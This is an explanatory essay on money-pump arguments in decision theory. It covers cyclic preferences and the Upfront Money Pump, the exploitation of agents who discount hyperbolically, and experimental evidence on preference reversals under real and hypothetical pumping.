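In 1997 Rabinowicz discovered that foresight stops the standard pump only because a refusal ends the series. Suppose instead that the dean makes exactly three offers and repeats any offer that the professor refuses. The professor then ends up with A if they accept no offers, C if they accept one, B if they accept two and A− if they accept all three.

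The professor accepts the last offer regardless of what they hold, because the trade is an improvement and nothing follows it. They also accept the second, because they know that they will accept the last one anyway, so accepting now takes them one step further along the series, which is again an improvement. The same reasoning applies to the first offer, where refusing would lead to B and accepting leads to A−. The sophisticated professor therefore accepts all three offers and pays $20 for the original contract.

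This calculation requires the professor to predict what they would do after refusing the first offer. If backward induction is right, refusing would be a mistake, and someone who has just made one mistake may expect to make another. Gustafsson shows how such doubts can block the pump. Suppose the professor expects to blunder after accepting the first offer and end up with C, but to choose sensibly after refusing it and get B. Refusing is then the right choice. The professor expects to blunder only after an irrational acceptance, so this expectation is compatible with having been rational so far.

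### Paying at the first offer

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's Upfront Money Pump avoids this problem. The professor again starts with A and knows all the offers in advance, but now accepting an offer ends the series and refusing it leads to the next one. The first offer is to pay $20 and keep A. The table is easiest to read from the bottom up.

| Offer | If the professor accepts | If the professor refuses | What they are really choosing between | Choice |
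|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | Second offer | A− and B | Accept |
| 2 | B | Third offer | B and C | Accept |
| 3 | C | Keeps A | C and A | Accept |

At the third offer, the professor would trade A for C. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to C, so they would accept it and take B instead. This means that refusing the first offer would lead to B, and they prefer A− to B, so they pay the $20. They could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but they know that they would not do so.

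At every offer, backward induction recommends the choice that ends the series. The proof, which works by contradiction, therefore needs only a weak assumption about the professor's future rationality: as long as they have made no irrational choice, they choose rationally and trust themselves to do so at any later offer they can reach without choosing irrationally.

1. Suppose it is rational to refuse the first offer. The professor then reaches the second offer still rational and still trusting their own judgement.
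2. Suppose it is also rational to refuse the second offer. The professor then expects to take C at the third. But they prefer B to C, so refusing the second offer is not rational after all, and they take B.
3. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B. But they prefer A− to B, so refusing the first offer is not rational either.

The proof does not depend on what the professor would do after a mistake. No similar proof works for the dean who repeats his offers. To show that refusing the dean's first offer is irrational, we would need to know that accepting it leads to A−. But if accepting is a mistake, we cannot infer from the weak assumption what the professor would do next.

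Foresight makes the professor pay here, although it protected them from the standard pump. A myopic professor would refuse to give away $20, refuse to trade A for B, and then trade A for C.

| Professor | Refusal ends the series | Dean repeats refused offers | Upfront Money Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Pays for A | Pays for A | Gets C free |
| Naive | May pay for A | May pay for A | Gets B or C free |
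| Sophisticated | Gets C free | Pays for A | Pays for A |

The scheme also works with longer cycles if the dean adds an offer for each extra option. He can even extract a fortune if a one-cent difference never changes the professor's preference between neighbouring contracts, however much the professor has already paid. His last offer would be C for one cent, the one before it B for two cents, the one before that A for three cents, and so on back to an opening offer of A for $1,000,000.02. The professor prefers each offer to the next, so they accept the first, and the dean has to make only one of the more than 100 million offers. Few real preferences would stay cyclic with payments this large. Someone facing a loss of a million dollars would probably care more about salary than about titles, and would no longer prefer A to the higher-paid B.

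In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty describes a scheme that requires no predictions. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and owns a pint of each. A seller offers her strawberry for vanilla and a little money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Each offer, if she accepts it, replaces a pint with one she likes better, whatever she does about the other two. If she accepts all three, she has the same ice cream and less money.

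This works only if her preferences between flavours do not depend on how much of each she already has and accepting one trade does not affect whether she accepts the others. It also requires goods that a person can own several of at once, which rules out the professor's contracts.

### An agent that plans

The forum essay *a confusion about preference orderings*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, argues that money pumps work only on agents that cannot plan, so cyclic preferences alone do not cause the loss. Suppose an agent in state A prefers C to A and A to B, but can reach C only through B. It should go to B, although it prefers A to B. A pairwise preference describes what the agent would choose if nothing came afterwards, not which step it will take in a longer series. An agent with cyclic preferences can likewise see that it would lose money by following them all the way round, and so need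 not follow them.

That is a good objection to the standard pump, but it largely fails against the Upfront Money Pump. There, the professor does plan, and their first step, giving up A for A−, goes against a pairwise preference. No choice follows the third offer, so by the essay's own definition of a preference they would take C. A planner who foresees this has to treat the second offer as a choice between B and C, and the first as a choice between A− and B.

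The professor could escape by planning to refuse all three offers and sticking to the plan. But only a resolute agent would turn down C at the third offer, when they prefer it to A and no later benefit depends on refusing. According to a footnote in the essay, it may also be impossible to define planning over a cycle, because it is unclear which outcome the agent should aim for. Avoiding A− is a reasonable aim, but it does not determine which of the other three contracts the professor should pursue.

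Some philosophers object that the professor could not have kept A, because at the first offer the professor cannot ensure that they will refuse the other two. Paying $20 would then be sensible. Gustafsson agrees that the payment seems rational given the professor's preferences, but says his argument is against the preferences themselves. The professor cannot secure A because those preferences form a cycle.

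Gustafsson gets from exploitation to irrationality by assuming that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. He also assumes that rationality cannot depend on luck, so it does not matter how unlikely the professor is to meet such a dean. In the earlier paper, Rabinowicz doubted that exploitation was enough to show irrationality. He held that we should judge preferences by their grounds as well as their consequences, and that a cycle may have good grounds when the options differ in several respects. The professor's reasons, for example, concern both title and salary, and each of the three comparisons seems sensible on its own.

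### Avoiding outcomes one would never choose

Gustafsson discusses another escape, called self-regulation, from Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016). A self-regulating agent avoids, where possible, any option from which rational later choices might lead to an outcome they would not have chosen from the full list. The professor would never choose A− from a list that included A, so they refuse the first offer of the Upfront Money Pump and keep their $20.

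Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still applies, since refusing leads to B and the professor prefers A− to B. According to Gustafsson, Ahmed answers that self-regulating agents avoid exploitation even if backward induction shows they are irrational. That answer seems right if the question is only what a cycle costs.

But Gustafsson also describes a pump that works on self-regulating agents. Suppose the professor holds a ticket that will give them A, B or C with equal probability. Before the draw, the dean offers to replace it, for $20, with another ticket that has the same chances. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer after the draw to exchange the contract they have won for the one they prefer to it, for $40. Suppose the professor would be willing to pay $40 for any of these exchanges.

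| Contract drawn | Keep the ticket and refuse all trades | Pay $20 before the draw | Refuse, then trade after the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A, less $20 | C, less $40 |
| B | B | B, less $20 | A, less $40 |
| C | C | C, less $20 | B, less $40 |

The professor knows that they would accept the exchange after the draw, whichever contract they had won. Refusing the first offer therefore gives them an equal chance of each contract for $40, and accepting it gives them the same chances for $20. They would choose neither from a list that included the free ticket, so self-regulation gives them no reason to avoid one rather than the other. They pay the $20, although they could have kept the original ticket for nothing.

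### Minding what one could have kept

The professor might prefer A− to B in general, but prefer B to "A− when I could have kept A". If so, they can refuse the first offer of the Upfront Money Pump even though they expect to end up with B. "A− when I could have kept A" counts as a separate outcome under Gustafsson's principle of individuation only if it is rational to care, for its own sake, about having been able to keep A.

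Gustafsson thinks it is not. Once the professor can no longer keep A, its loss is a sunk cost. The escape looks more plausible at the first offer, when the professor still has A. Gustafsson replies that the professor knows they would not end up with A even if they refused, and so should regard it as already lost.

This reply is less convincing than the rest of his argument. The payment counts as exploitation only because the professor could have kept A for free, so it seems strange to forbid them to mind that fact. A professor whose dislike of being exploited is strong enough will keep the $20, whether or not the dislike is rational.

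### One choice among three contracts

In Gustafsson's 2013 argument, the dean would offer all three contracts at once. Nobody loses money in this version. The supposed fault is that the professor would prefer another contract to whichever one they took.

*The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* objected that a single choice cannot reveal a cycle. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, accepts that the person has cyclic preferences but denies that they must spoil the choice. Pairwise preferences show what someone would take when offered two options, but they settle what the person prefers among three only if an option rejected in a pair must also be rejected in any larger set containing the same rival.

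Levy's example is Broome's traveller, Maurice. Offered home, Rome and mountaineering together, he may happily choose Rome because that would not seem cowardly. Levy argues that even someone without such a good reason could choose contentedly. They might see an option differently when both of the others are available, or decide to pick at random.

Rabinowicz similarly calls a cycle benign if at least one option is worth choosing when all of them are available, and vicious if none is. Someone with a benign cycle can answer the synchronic argument, but has no protection against a dean who repeats his offers or against the Upfront Money Pump, because each decision in those cases comes down to two outcomes. Levy concludes that money-pump arguments fail with or without a series of trades. His case against the versions with a series relies on older objections, such as that people can foresee the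 trades, but the sophisticated professor foresees them and is still exploited.

### If tastes change between the offers

The economists Block and Barnett (2012), in *Transitivity and the Money Pump*, object that a person makes the choices in a money pump at different times and may have changed their mind in between. They imagine an American, Green, who pays $5 to change US$100 into Canadian dollars for a trip, then cancels the trip and pays another $5 to change the money back. Green has lost $10 but has done nothing irrational. Block and Barnett concede that if people could make truly simultaneous choices, the money pump would be a major and perhaps fatal problem for their view.

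They are right about Green, and right that three choices on different dates do not prove that someone has cyclic preferences. But Green's preference changed because his plans did, and the money-pump argument concerns people whose preferences stay the same, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz state. The person must hold the preferences at the same time, but need not make the choices at the same time. In the Upfront Money Pump, the professor makes only one choice, paying at the first offer because they predict what they would do at the other two. Their tastes therefore have no time to change before they lose the money. The objection would apply only if the professor expected their preferences to change before the later offers.

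A comment on *a confusion about preference orderings* shows how to tell cyclic preferences from changing ones even when the trades take time. Someone who likes green shirts at weekends and red ones on weekdays might pay $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday, and get what they want each time. But suppose that, for next Monday, they prefer yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. They start with a ticket for a red shirt that day, trade it for a yellow ticket, trade that for a green one, and then pay $1 to get the red ticket back. Every ticket is for the same Monday, so a difference between weekday and weekend tastes cannot explain the loss.

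Paul Anand, Sven Ove Hansson and Robert Nozick objected in 1993 that people must be allowed to revise their preferences. Hansson suggested that a new offer might itself cause the revision. In the Upfront Money Pump, however, the professor knows every offer from the start, so none is new. More importantly, Gustafsson does not object to people revising their preferences. If the professor has to stop preferring C to A to keep their money, that supports Gustafsson's claim that something was wrong with the original preferences.

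Block and Barnett similarly suggest that anyone worried about losing money can change their ranking. They add that anyone who keeps it shows that they prefer losing the money to any alternative. But the professor prefers A to A−, and pays only because they expect to end up with B otherwise. Dougherty argues that it is fair to assume constant preferences because the dispute is about whether a rational person may have cyclic preferences at all. A professor who gives up the cycle before the first offer is safe from the dean, but is no longer an example of someone with cyclic preferences.

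## Exploiting an agent whose preferences shift predictably

The professor ranks the three contracts the same way throughout the dean's offers. Ben discounts hyperbolically, so he prefers $100 on day 13 to $50 on day 10 until two days before the $50 is due, and then he prefers the $50. A trader who can predict this change can profit from it, but only by making offers at the right times. However, some people who pay to act on their changing preferences lose nothing by doing so.

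### Different wants on different days

The person who likes green shirts at weekends and red ones on weekdays could save $104 a year in swaps by wearing red all the time. But they would rather pay the $104 and keep swapping than wear red all year for free, and they have this preference on every day of the year. Green on Saturday and green on Monday are different goods, and their ranking of those goods never changes.

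*Consistencies as meta preferences* makes the same point about travel. Someone who prefers San Jose to Berkeley, Berkeley to San Francisco and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time in taxis. Someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose makes the same trips for good reasons.

Suppose people can trade tickets for a shirt to wear next Monday, first on the Friday before and again on Monday morning. Because the tickets fix the day the shirt is worn, we can use them to test whether a person can lose by trading.

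| Kind of preference | Friday's ranking of Monday's shirts | Monday's ranking of Monday's shirts | What a trader can sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies with the day of wearing | Red ≻ green | Red ≻ green | One red ticket, to someone who starts with a green one |
| Shifts as Monday approaches | Red ≻ green | Green ≻ red | A red ticket on Friday and the old green one on Monday |
| Cycle | Red ≻ green ≻ yellow ≻ red | The same | Yellow for red, green for yellow and red for green, all on Friday, and then yellow again |

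Someone with a preference cycle can pay for all three trades and have their original ticket back within a minute. Someone whose preference shifts also gets their original ticket back, but the trader has to wait until Monday to sell it to them.

### Two swaps

Ben's preferences shift over time. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026) explain that economists treat such a person as a collection of selves, one for each date, and call the person naive if they overestimate how patient their later selves will be. Suppose Ben is naive, has k = 1, and starts with a right to $50 on day 10.

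1. On day 0 the $50 is worth $4.55 to him and the $100 is worth $7.14. The trader offers to swap the first for the second for $1, and Ben accepts.
2. On day 10 the $50 would be worth $50 to him and the $100 is worth $25. The trader offers to swap back for $20, and Ben accepts again.

Ben now has the $50 he started with and is $21 poorer. On both days, he would rather have made neither trade than both. On day 0, keeping the $50 is worth $4.55 to him, while paying $1 that day to end up with $30 on day 10 is worth $1.73. On day 10, $50 is better than $30.

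Ben's loss depends on his making both swaps, which together gain him nothing on any date. If he had started with the $100, the trader could have made only the swap on day 10. Ben would then have given up $100 on day 13 for $30 on day 10, a terrible rate and not what he had planned, but he would at least have got some money three days earlier.

Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, shows that someone who applies the same pattern of discounting every day is open to this kind of loss if and only if the pattern is not exponential. The result depends on applying the same pattern every day, because if Ben's hyperbolic weights stayed attached to calendar dates, he would refuse to swap back.

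### Why one pair gives one round

To exploit an agent whose preferences reverse, a trader needs to make offers both before and after the reversal. The standard argument against non-exponential discounting omits this step and goes straight from reversal to exploitation. Callender's *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* sets out that argument before rejecting it. The table shows the most Ben would pay on various days to swap the reward he likes less for the one he likes more.

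| Day | Ben prefers | Most he would pay to swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $2.60 |
| 4 | $100 | $2.86 |
| 7 | $100 | $1.79 |
| 8 | Neither | Nothing |
| 9 | $50 | $5.00 |
| 10 | $50 | $25.00 |

A trader who knew exactly how Ben discounts would offer the swaps on days 4 and 10 and take nearly $28. A trader who offered both swaps only on day 0 would collect a single fee, because Ben would refuse to swap back. A trader who did not know when Ben would change his mind could leave both swaps open from day 0 at $2.50 each, and Ben would pay on day 0 and again on day 9, for a total of $5. The dean does not have to time the offers, because the professor will accept all three trades in one meeting.

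The trader cannot run a second round with the same two rewards. The hyperbolic values of the $50 and the $100 are equal at only one time, so Ben's ranking flips only once. After that, his preference for the $50 only gets stronger as day 10 approaches, so the trader cannot sell him the $100 again before he takes the $50.

New rewards would allow more rounds of exploitation. Ainslie (1991), in *Derivation of "rational" economic behavior from hyperbolic discount curves*, imagines a man who is just willing to pay $1,000 for a used skimobile at the start of each winter. In the spring a store offers him $250 for it. Keeping it would save him $1,000 nine months later, but at a hyperbolic discount rate of k = 1 per month that saving is worth only $100 to him now, so he sells. Three months earlier he would have planned to keep it, because the $250 was then worth $62.50 to him and the $1,000 saving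 was worth $76.92. The reversal happens again every year because he faces a new $250 offer and a new $1,000 saving.

Ainslie says the man's neighbours could get rich by buying the skimobile every spring for $500 and selling it back every fall for $1,000. Over a single year this is a very expensive loan, which a consistently impatient person might also accept. Unlike that person, the owner discounts hyperbolically, so more than eight months before the sale he would rather keep the skimobile than sell it at that price.

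If someone's ranking swings back and forth, a trader could charge them several times for swapping the same goods. Suppose someone prefers Friday's concert to Friday's party every morning but prefers the party every evening. A trader with tickets to both could charge for a swap twice a day until Friday. Discounting alone does not make Ben's ranking swing back and forth.

### Laibson's three periods

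*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) works out what a monopolist can take from a naive consumer called Naif. She lives for three periods and consumes c₁, c₂ and c₃. Her utility in each period is the logarithm of her consumption. She discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = ½ and δ = 1, so she gives utility in each later period half the weight of utility now. Her selves in the three periods value consumption as follows.

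- Period 1: ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)
- Period 2: ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃
- Period 3: ln c₃

In period 1, she gives periods 2 and 3 equal weight and expects to keep doing so. But once period 2 arrives, she will give it twice the weight of period 3.

Naif starts with the endowment (3, 2, 1), meaning three units to consume in period 1, two in period 2 and one in period 3. The monopolist, whom Laibson calls Arbitrageur, makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer each period and tries to keep as many units as possible.

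In period 1, Arbitrageur looks for the cheapest bundle that Naif likes as much as her endowment. Her weights are 1, ½ and ½, so she gets the most from a given number of units when she consumes them in the ratio 2:1:1. The offer therefore has the form (2x, x, x), with

ln 2x + ½(ln x + ln x) = ln 3 + ½(ln 2 + ln 1).

This simplifies to 2x² = 3√2, so x is about 1.46 and the offer is about (2.91, 1.46, 1.46). Naif is indifferent, and accepts. (A tiny addition to the offer would make her strictly prefer it.)

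In period 2, she has 1.46 units for each of the remaining periods but now wants to consume in the ratio 2:1. The cheapest acceptable offer has the form (2y, y), with

ln 2y + ½ ln y = ln x + ½ ln x.

This gives y = x/2^(2/3), or about 0.92. She accepts 1.84 units for period 2 and 0.92 for period 3.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| After the offer in period 1 | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
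| After the offer in period 2 | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |

Naif ends up with less in every period than she had at the start. As with Ben, one trade delays a reward and the next brings it forward again, and the trader profits both times. But she loses only about 5.6% of her endowment, even though β = ½ is a strong present bias. In period 3 she has nothing left to exchange, so the trading stops.

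### When foresight protects the agent

A sophisticated consumer with the same endowment would refuse the offer in period 1. She knows that accepting it would lead to (2.91, 1.84, 0.92), which she values in period 1 at 1.33, compared with 1.45 for (3, 2, 1).

Arbitrageur cannot find a better offer. The consumer knows that whatever she saves for the last two periods, her period-2 self will accept a trade that leaves it in the ratio 2:1. She therefore judges every offer as if it had the form (c₁, 2c, c). To find the cheapest such bundle that she would accept, Arbitrageur minimises c₁ + 3c, subject to

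ln c₁ + ½(ln 2c + ln c) = ln 3 + ½(ln 2 + ln 1).

At the minimum, c₁ = 3c, and putting this into the condition gives c = 1. The cheapest acceptable offer is therefore (3, 2, 1), which is what she already has.

This result depends on the endowment. The 2 and the 1 are already in the ratio that her period-2 self likes best, so if she refuses the offer in period 1, nobody can profit from her in period 2. Ahmed gives an example in which a refusal is less safe. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, she counts a unit on Thursday as worth 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday. On Tuesday, with Wednesday only a day away, she counts it as worth only 0.2. She gets two offers:

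- On Monday, give up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday.
- On Tuesday, give up 40 units on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday.

| Monday's offer | Tuesday's offer | Wednesday | Thursday | Value to Alice on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Refuse | 40 | 90 | 112 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 60 | 60 | 108 |
| Accept | Accept | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Refuse | Accept | 70 | 20 | 86 |

A naive Alice accepts Monday's offer because she hopes for the outcome worth 112. On Tuesday she accepts again, because she now values 40 units on Thursday only as much as 8 units on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 units on each day instead of 60.

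Ahmed says in a footnote that foresight makes no difference here. That is true if Tuesday's offer will come whatever Alice does on Monday. She knows that she will accept it, so on Monday accepting is worth 90 to her and refusing is worth 86. She accepts, and knowingly loses 10 units on each day. But if Tuesday's offer comes only if she accepts Monday's, refusing is worth 108 and she keeps her 60 units on each day. Likewise, foresight protected the professor from the standard money pump, which could be stopped by refusing an offer, but not from a dean who repeated his offers.

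### The price of commitment

In Laibson's example, the sophisticated consumer refuses (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) only because she expects to undo it later. If the bundle came with a guarantee that nobody would trade with her in period 2, she would like it exactly as much as her endowment of six units. The bundle contains 0.17 fewer units, so she would give up at most that amount, nearly 3% of her endowment, for a binding plan. Naif gives up the same 0.17 units for the plan without the guarantee, because she doesn't think she needs one, and then gives up another 0.16 units to get out of the plan.

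Laibson had earlier pointed out that some ordinary assets provide this kind of commitment, such as retirement accounts with penalties for early withdrawal and houses, which are costly to sell. In the later work he lists problems with commitment contracts. A contract would have to be complex enough to allow for unforeseen needs, and an irreversible one is risky for someone who may have made a mistake. A third party could also help the consumer break the contract. In this example, her period-2 self would pay up to 0.16 units for that help.

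Sometimes a trader can create the need for commitment and then charge for it. Suppose a sophisticated Ben already holds the $100, and knows that on day 10 the trader will offer him the $50 for it at a fee of $20. He expects to accept and be left with $30 on day 10, which is worth $2.73 to him on day 0, while being sure of keeping the $100 would be worth $7.14. He would therefore pay up to about $4.40 on day 0 for a lock that makes the $100 impossible to trade. He could have kept the $100 for free by refusing the offer on day 10, as a resolute Ben would do without a lock, so this payment fits the definition of a money pump. This resembles the Upfront Money Pump, where the professor also pays in advance because they do not trust their later choices.

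People may also be able to protect their plans without outside help. Ainslie reports that even pigeons and rats can learn to use devices that only stop them from reversing their choices later. But he thinks such devices are of limited use in everyday life, and that people rely more on treating each choice as a precedent for later ones.

In an example from a 1991 paper, a man decides at midnight whether to stay up two more hours. The fun is worth 64 units to him then and feeling rested at work the next day is worth 49, so he stays up. But if he thinks tonight's choice will settle what he does for ten nights, going to bed is worth 105 and staying up only 78. Bundling choices like this would not change an exponential discounter's mind, because the ratio between the two values would be the same every night. It works for a hyperbolic discounter because the fun of later nights is further away,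 so it lacks the extra weight he gives to immediate rewards.

The rule is fragile because the outcome the man likes best tonight is to stay up once and go to bed on time from then on, which is worth 120. He follows the rule only as long as he believes that one exception will lead to others.

A rule may also reduce a trader's profits without eliminating them. Ainslie's skimobile owner also owns a sailboat, and faces a similar sale every six months for about 20 years. If he treats all 40 choices as one, the lowest price he will accept rises from $100 to $354. He then turns down the store's $250, but by the same calculation he would still sell to a neighbour for $500.

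### What competition prevents

Arbitrageur can take units from Naif because nobody else makes her an offer. Suppose instead that many traders compete, and she can exchange a unit in any period for a unit in any other. In period 1, she trades half a unit of period-2 consumption for half a unit in period 3, which gives her (3, 1.5, 1.5). In period 2, she changes her mind as before and reverses the trade, so she has (3, 2, 1) again and has lost nothing.

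In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove that, under several conditions, no consumer in a competitive equilibrium makes a series of trades that strictly reduces their endowment. This holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour.

- Preferences are time-separable. Each self's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each period, and each term rises with consumption in that period but at a decreasing rate.
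- Consumers know current and future prices, and the prices do not later turn out to be different.
- Trading is free. In an earlier version of the work, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only if people have wrong beliefs about their own future behaviour.

Trading at fixed prices does not change the market value of what a person holds. A bundle with less in every period is worth less, so a person could end up with one only by discarding wealth. With separable preferences, no self has a reason to do that, because a later self who receives more wealth will not consume less in any period.

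Without separability, someone may have a reason. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, adapt an example from Laibson and Yariv in which the period-1 self cares only about c₃, while the period-2 self has the utility

ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, with α between 0 and 1.

Suppose α is ½, all prices are 1, and the person has wealth of 1. If the period-1 self saves all of it, the period-2 self spends it all on c₂ and leaves nothing for period 3. If the period-1 self throws half away, the period-2 self is poor enough to put the remaining half into c₃. A period-1 self who foresees this prefers to discard half the wealth. Competition cannot prevent this loss, because it results from the person's foresight rather than from bad prices.

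Selden and Wei give another condition that rules out such losses, called effective consistency. A person's plan is effectively consistent if naive and sophisticated choice lead to the same consumption at all prices, and someone with one unchanging utility function would also choose that consumption. The condition holds, for example, if the amount spent in period 1 does not depend on later prices and both selves' utilities have a particular form. If every consumer has suitable preferences of this kind and correct price expectations, a competitive equilibrium exists in which nobody loses in this way.

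Laibson's consumer meets the condition. With her β and δ, Selden and Wei's formula gives the unchanging utility function

ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃.

Someone with this function and six units to spend at equal prices would choose (3, 2, 1), the same bundle that Naif and the sophisticated consumer end up with. Neither effective consistency nor time-separable preferences implies the other.

Neither condition protects people outside a competitive market. Naif meets both, but Arbitrageur still takes a third of a unit from her by offering her one bundle at a time. The results also don't cover the professor, because both assume that each self has a utility function and therefore no preference cycle. Competition among deans would probably bring the fee for each trade down to what the trade costs them, but if that cost was above zero, a myopic professor would keep paying it.

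### Fair trades that every self regrets

Trading freely at fair prices can still harm someone whose preferences shift. Laibson gives the same consumer a different endowment, (2.5, 2, 1.5), and lets her exchange units one for one. She again ends up with (3, 2, 1), whether she is naive or sophisticated.

| | Value to period-1 self | Value to period-2 self | Value to period-3 self |
|---|---|---|---|
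| Endowment (2.5, 2, 1.5) | 1.47 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| After trading (3, 2, 1) | 1.45 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

All three selves would have preferred no trade. The naive consumer trades because she expects to consume (3, 1.5, 1.5), which her period-1 self values at 1.50, but she changes her mind in period 2.

The sophisticated consumer knows that she will end up with (3, 2, 1), but she can't keep her endowment by refusing to trade in period 1. Her period-2 self would exchange the remaining (2, 1.5) for about (2.33, 1.17), because she would then want twice as much in period 2 as in period 3. Her period-1 self values that outcome at only 1.42. So she brings half a unit forward in period 1, which is the best she can do without a commitment.

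This is not a money pump, because no trader has made a profit at her expense. She still has six units, with more in period 1 and less in period 3. An investigator who looked only for traders' profits would miss the harm. Closing the market would make every self better off. So would a binding plan, if she was sophisticated enough to buy one in period 1 and nobody later helped her get out of it.

### Cycles and shifts compared

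The table compares the professor's constant cycle with a shift like Ben's, which comes from discounting.

| | Constant cycle | Predictable shift |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds possible | As many as the trader likes, until the payments themselves change the ranking | One for each pair of dated rewards, and more only if new rewards arrive or the ranking swings back |
| Effect of foresight | Stops the standard pump, but not a dean who repeats refused offers, and makes the agent pay in the Upfront Money Pump | Stops the two swaps if the later offer depends on accepting the earlier one, but not always if it comes anyway, and can make the agent pay for commitment |
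| Control of timing needed | None, since all the trades can take place in one meeting | The trader must have an offer open both before and after the switch |
| Defences available | Giving up the cycle, resolutely refusing to trade, or minding the loss of what one could have kept | Binding commitments, resoluteness, treating choices as precedents, or trading in a competitive market |

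## Exploitation in experiments and markets

The dean who trades contracts and the trader who profits from Ben are imaginary. Sarah Lichtenstein tried a money pump on a real person, a student she interviewed after he had repeatedly chosen between bets and put prices on them. A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic records the attempt.

### One round with a student

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result | Student's last price |
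|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11/36, for 1,600 points | 25/36, for 150 points | 385 points | 550 points |
| Bet B | 35/36, for 400 points | 1/36, for 100 points | 386 points | 400 points |

The student had chosen Bet B over Bet A all three times, but had always put a higher price on Bet A. When Lichtenstein pointed this out, he said it was "kind of strange" but that he had no qualms about it. She then talked him through three trades:

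1. He pays her 550 points for Bet A.
2. He swaps Bet A for Bet B, which he would rather play.
3. He sells her Bet B for 401 points, one more than his price.

He now has neither bet, as at the start, and has lost 550 − 401 = 149 points. Over ten rounds he would lose 1,490 points. But as soon as he had made the swap, he remarked that he was losing money, and after the third trade he asked how many times they were going to do this.

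The first trade is the doubtful one, because he might never have offered to buy Bet A for 550 points himself. That seems to have been his selling price, and he agreed to buy at that price only after Lichtenstein suggested that someone who thought the bet was worth 550 points ought to pay it.

He saw the problem but did not know how to fix it. To be consistent, he could have cut his price for Bet A to 399 points, but he said he would do that only to look rational. Or he could have chosen Bet A, but he would not have been happier playing it. By the end of the interview he had not settled on any change.

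### Pumping with real money

In 1985 Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien took real money from people in this way, in an experiment Braga (2003) describes in *Preference Reversal*. Participants saw six pairs of bets, each with a P-bet (likely to win a little) and a $-bet (less likely to win a lot). They chose one bet from each pair and priced all twelve bets, then repeated both tasks in a second run.

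In one group, the experimenters also made one round of trades for every pair of bets on which a participant's choice and prices conflicted. Participants knew that the experimenters could make any trade that fitted their answers, but not that the experimenters planned to money-pump them. Someone who chose the P-bet but priced it at $3 and the $-bet at $5 had to buy the $-bet for $5, swap it for the P-bet and sell that for $3, losing $2 from a stake of $7.

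| | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Each round of trades costs a person the price gap. Multiplying the averages suggests people in the pumped group lost roughly $8 each in the first run and $3 in the second.

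Braga concludes that people became less inconsistent after being pumped. Their reversals fell by a third, compared with a ninth in the other group. But the pumped group started with more reversals, and the two groups were almost level in the second run, so some of the difference may be chance. The price gaps shrank in both groups.

In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu made the lesson clearer by pumping people immediately after each inconsistent answer and repeating the same pair of bets until the person's choice and prices agreed. The 29 people who reversed on the first pair stopped after an average of only 1.7 rounds. The table, calculated from Braga's account, separates people the experimenters had already pumped from those they had not.

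| Pair of bets | Reversals among people not yet pumped | Reversals among people already pumped |
|---|---|---|
| First | 29 of 83 | None yet pumped |
| Second | 11 of 54 | 5 of 29 |
| Third | 6 of 43 | 1 of 40 |

Reversals became rarer even among people who had lost nothing, but on the third pair they were much rarer among those who had lost something. The people who had got through two pairs without a reversal were probably more consistent to begin with, so those who had lost something do seem to have learned from it.

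### New preferences or new prices?

Chu and Chu's participants may have learned only how to give answers that nobody could exploit. They never played the bets, so it made no difference to them which one they said they preferred, as long as their prices matched that choice.

Other evidence suggests that people mainly change their prices. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reviews experiments by Todd Cherry, Jason Shogren and others in which people who had been pumped mostly lowered their prices for $-bets. Hypothetical examples of money pumps had similar effects, and people also lowered their prices for other long-shot lotteries. This fits the earlier evidence that people overprice $-bets relative to their choices. But someone who learns to name low prices for long shots has not necessarily discovered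 what those bets are worth to them. The student in the transcript rejected lowering his price because the lower price would not have been his real one.

Preference reversals can also disappear without a money pump. In *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, Kim and Hoffman (2015) let people watch the lotteries being played before they chose between them and priced them.

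People may learn less from ordinary market experience than from a money pump. In an experiment by James Cox and David Grether, participants bid to sell bets in repeated auctions where the lowest bidder sold at the second-lowest price. By the fifth auction, the share of P-bet choices that conflicted with people's prices had fallen from 75% to 28%. Loomes and colleagues suspected that people were simply moving their prices towards the low market price they had just seen, so they set the price at the median bid and had 175 students buy and sell a P-bet and a $-bet in six rounds of each auction.

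| Prices compared with choices | Chose P-bet, priced $-bet higher: round 1 → round 6 | Chose $-bet, priced P-bet higher: round 1 → round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices | 49 → 42 | 10 → 19 |
| Buying prices | 39 → 41 | 10 → 12 |

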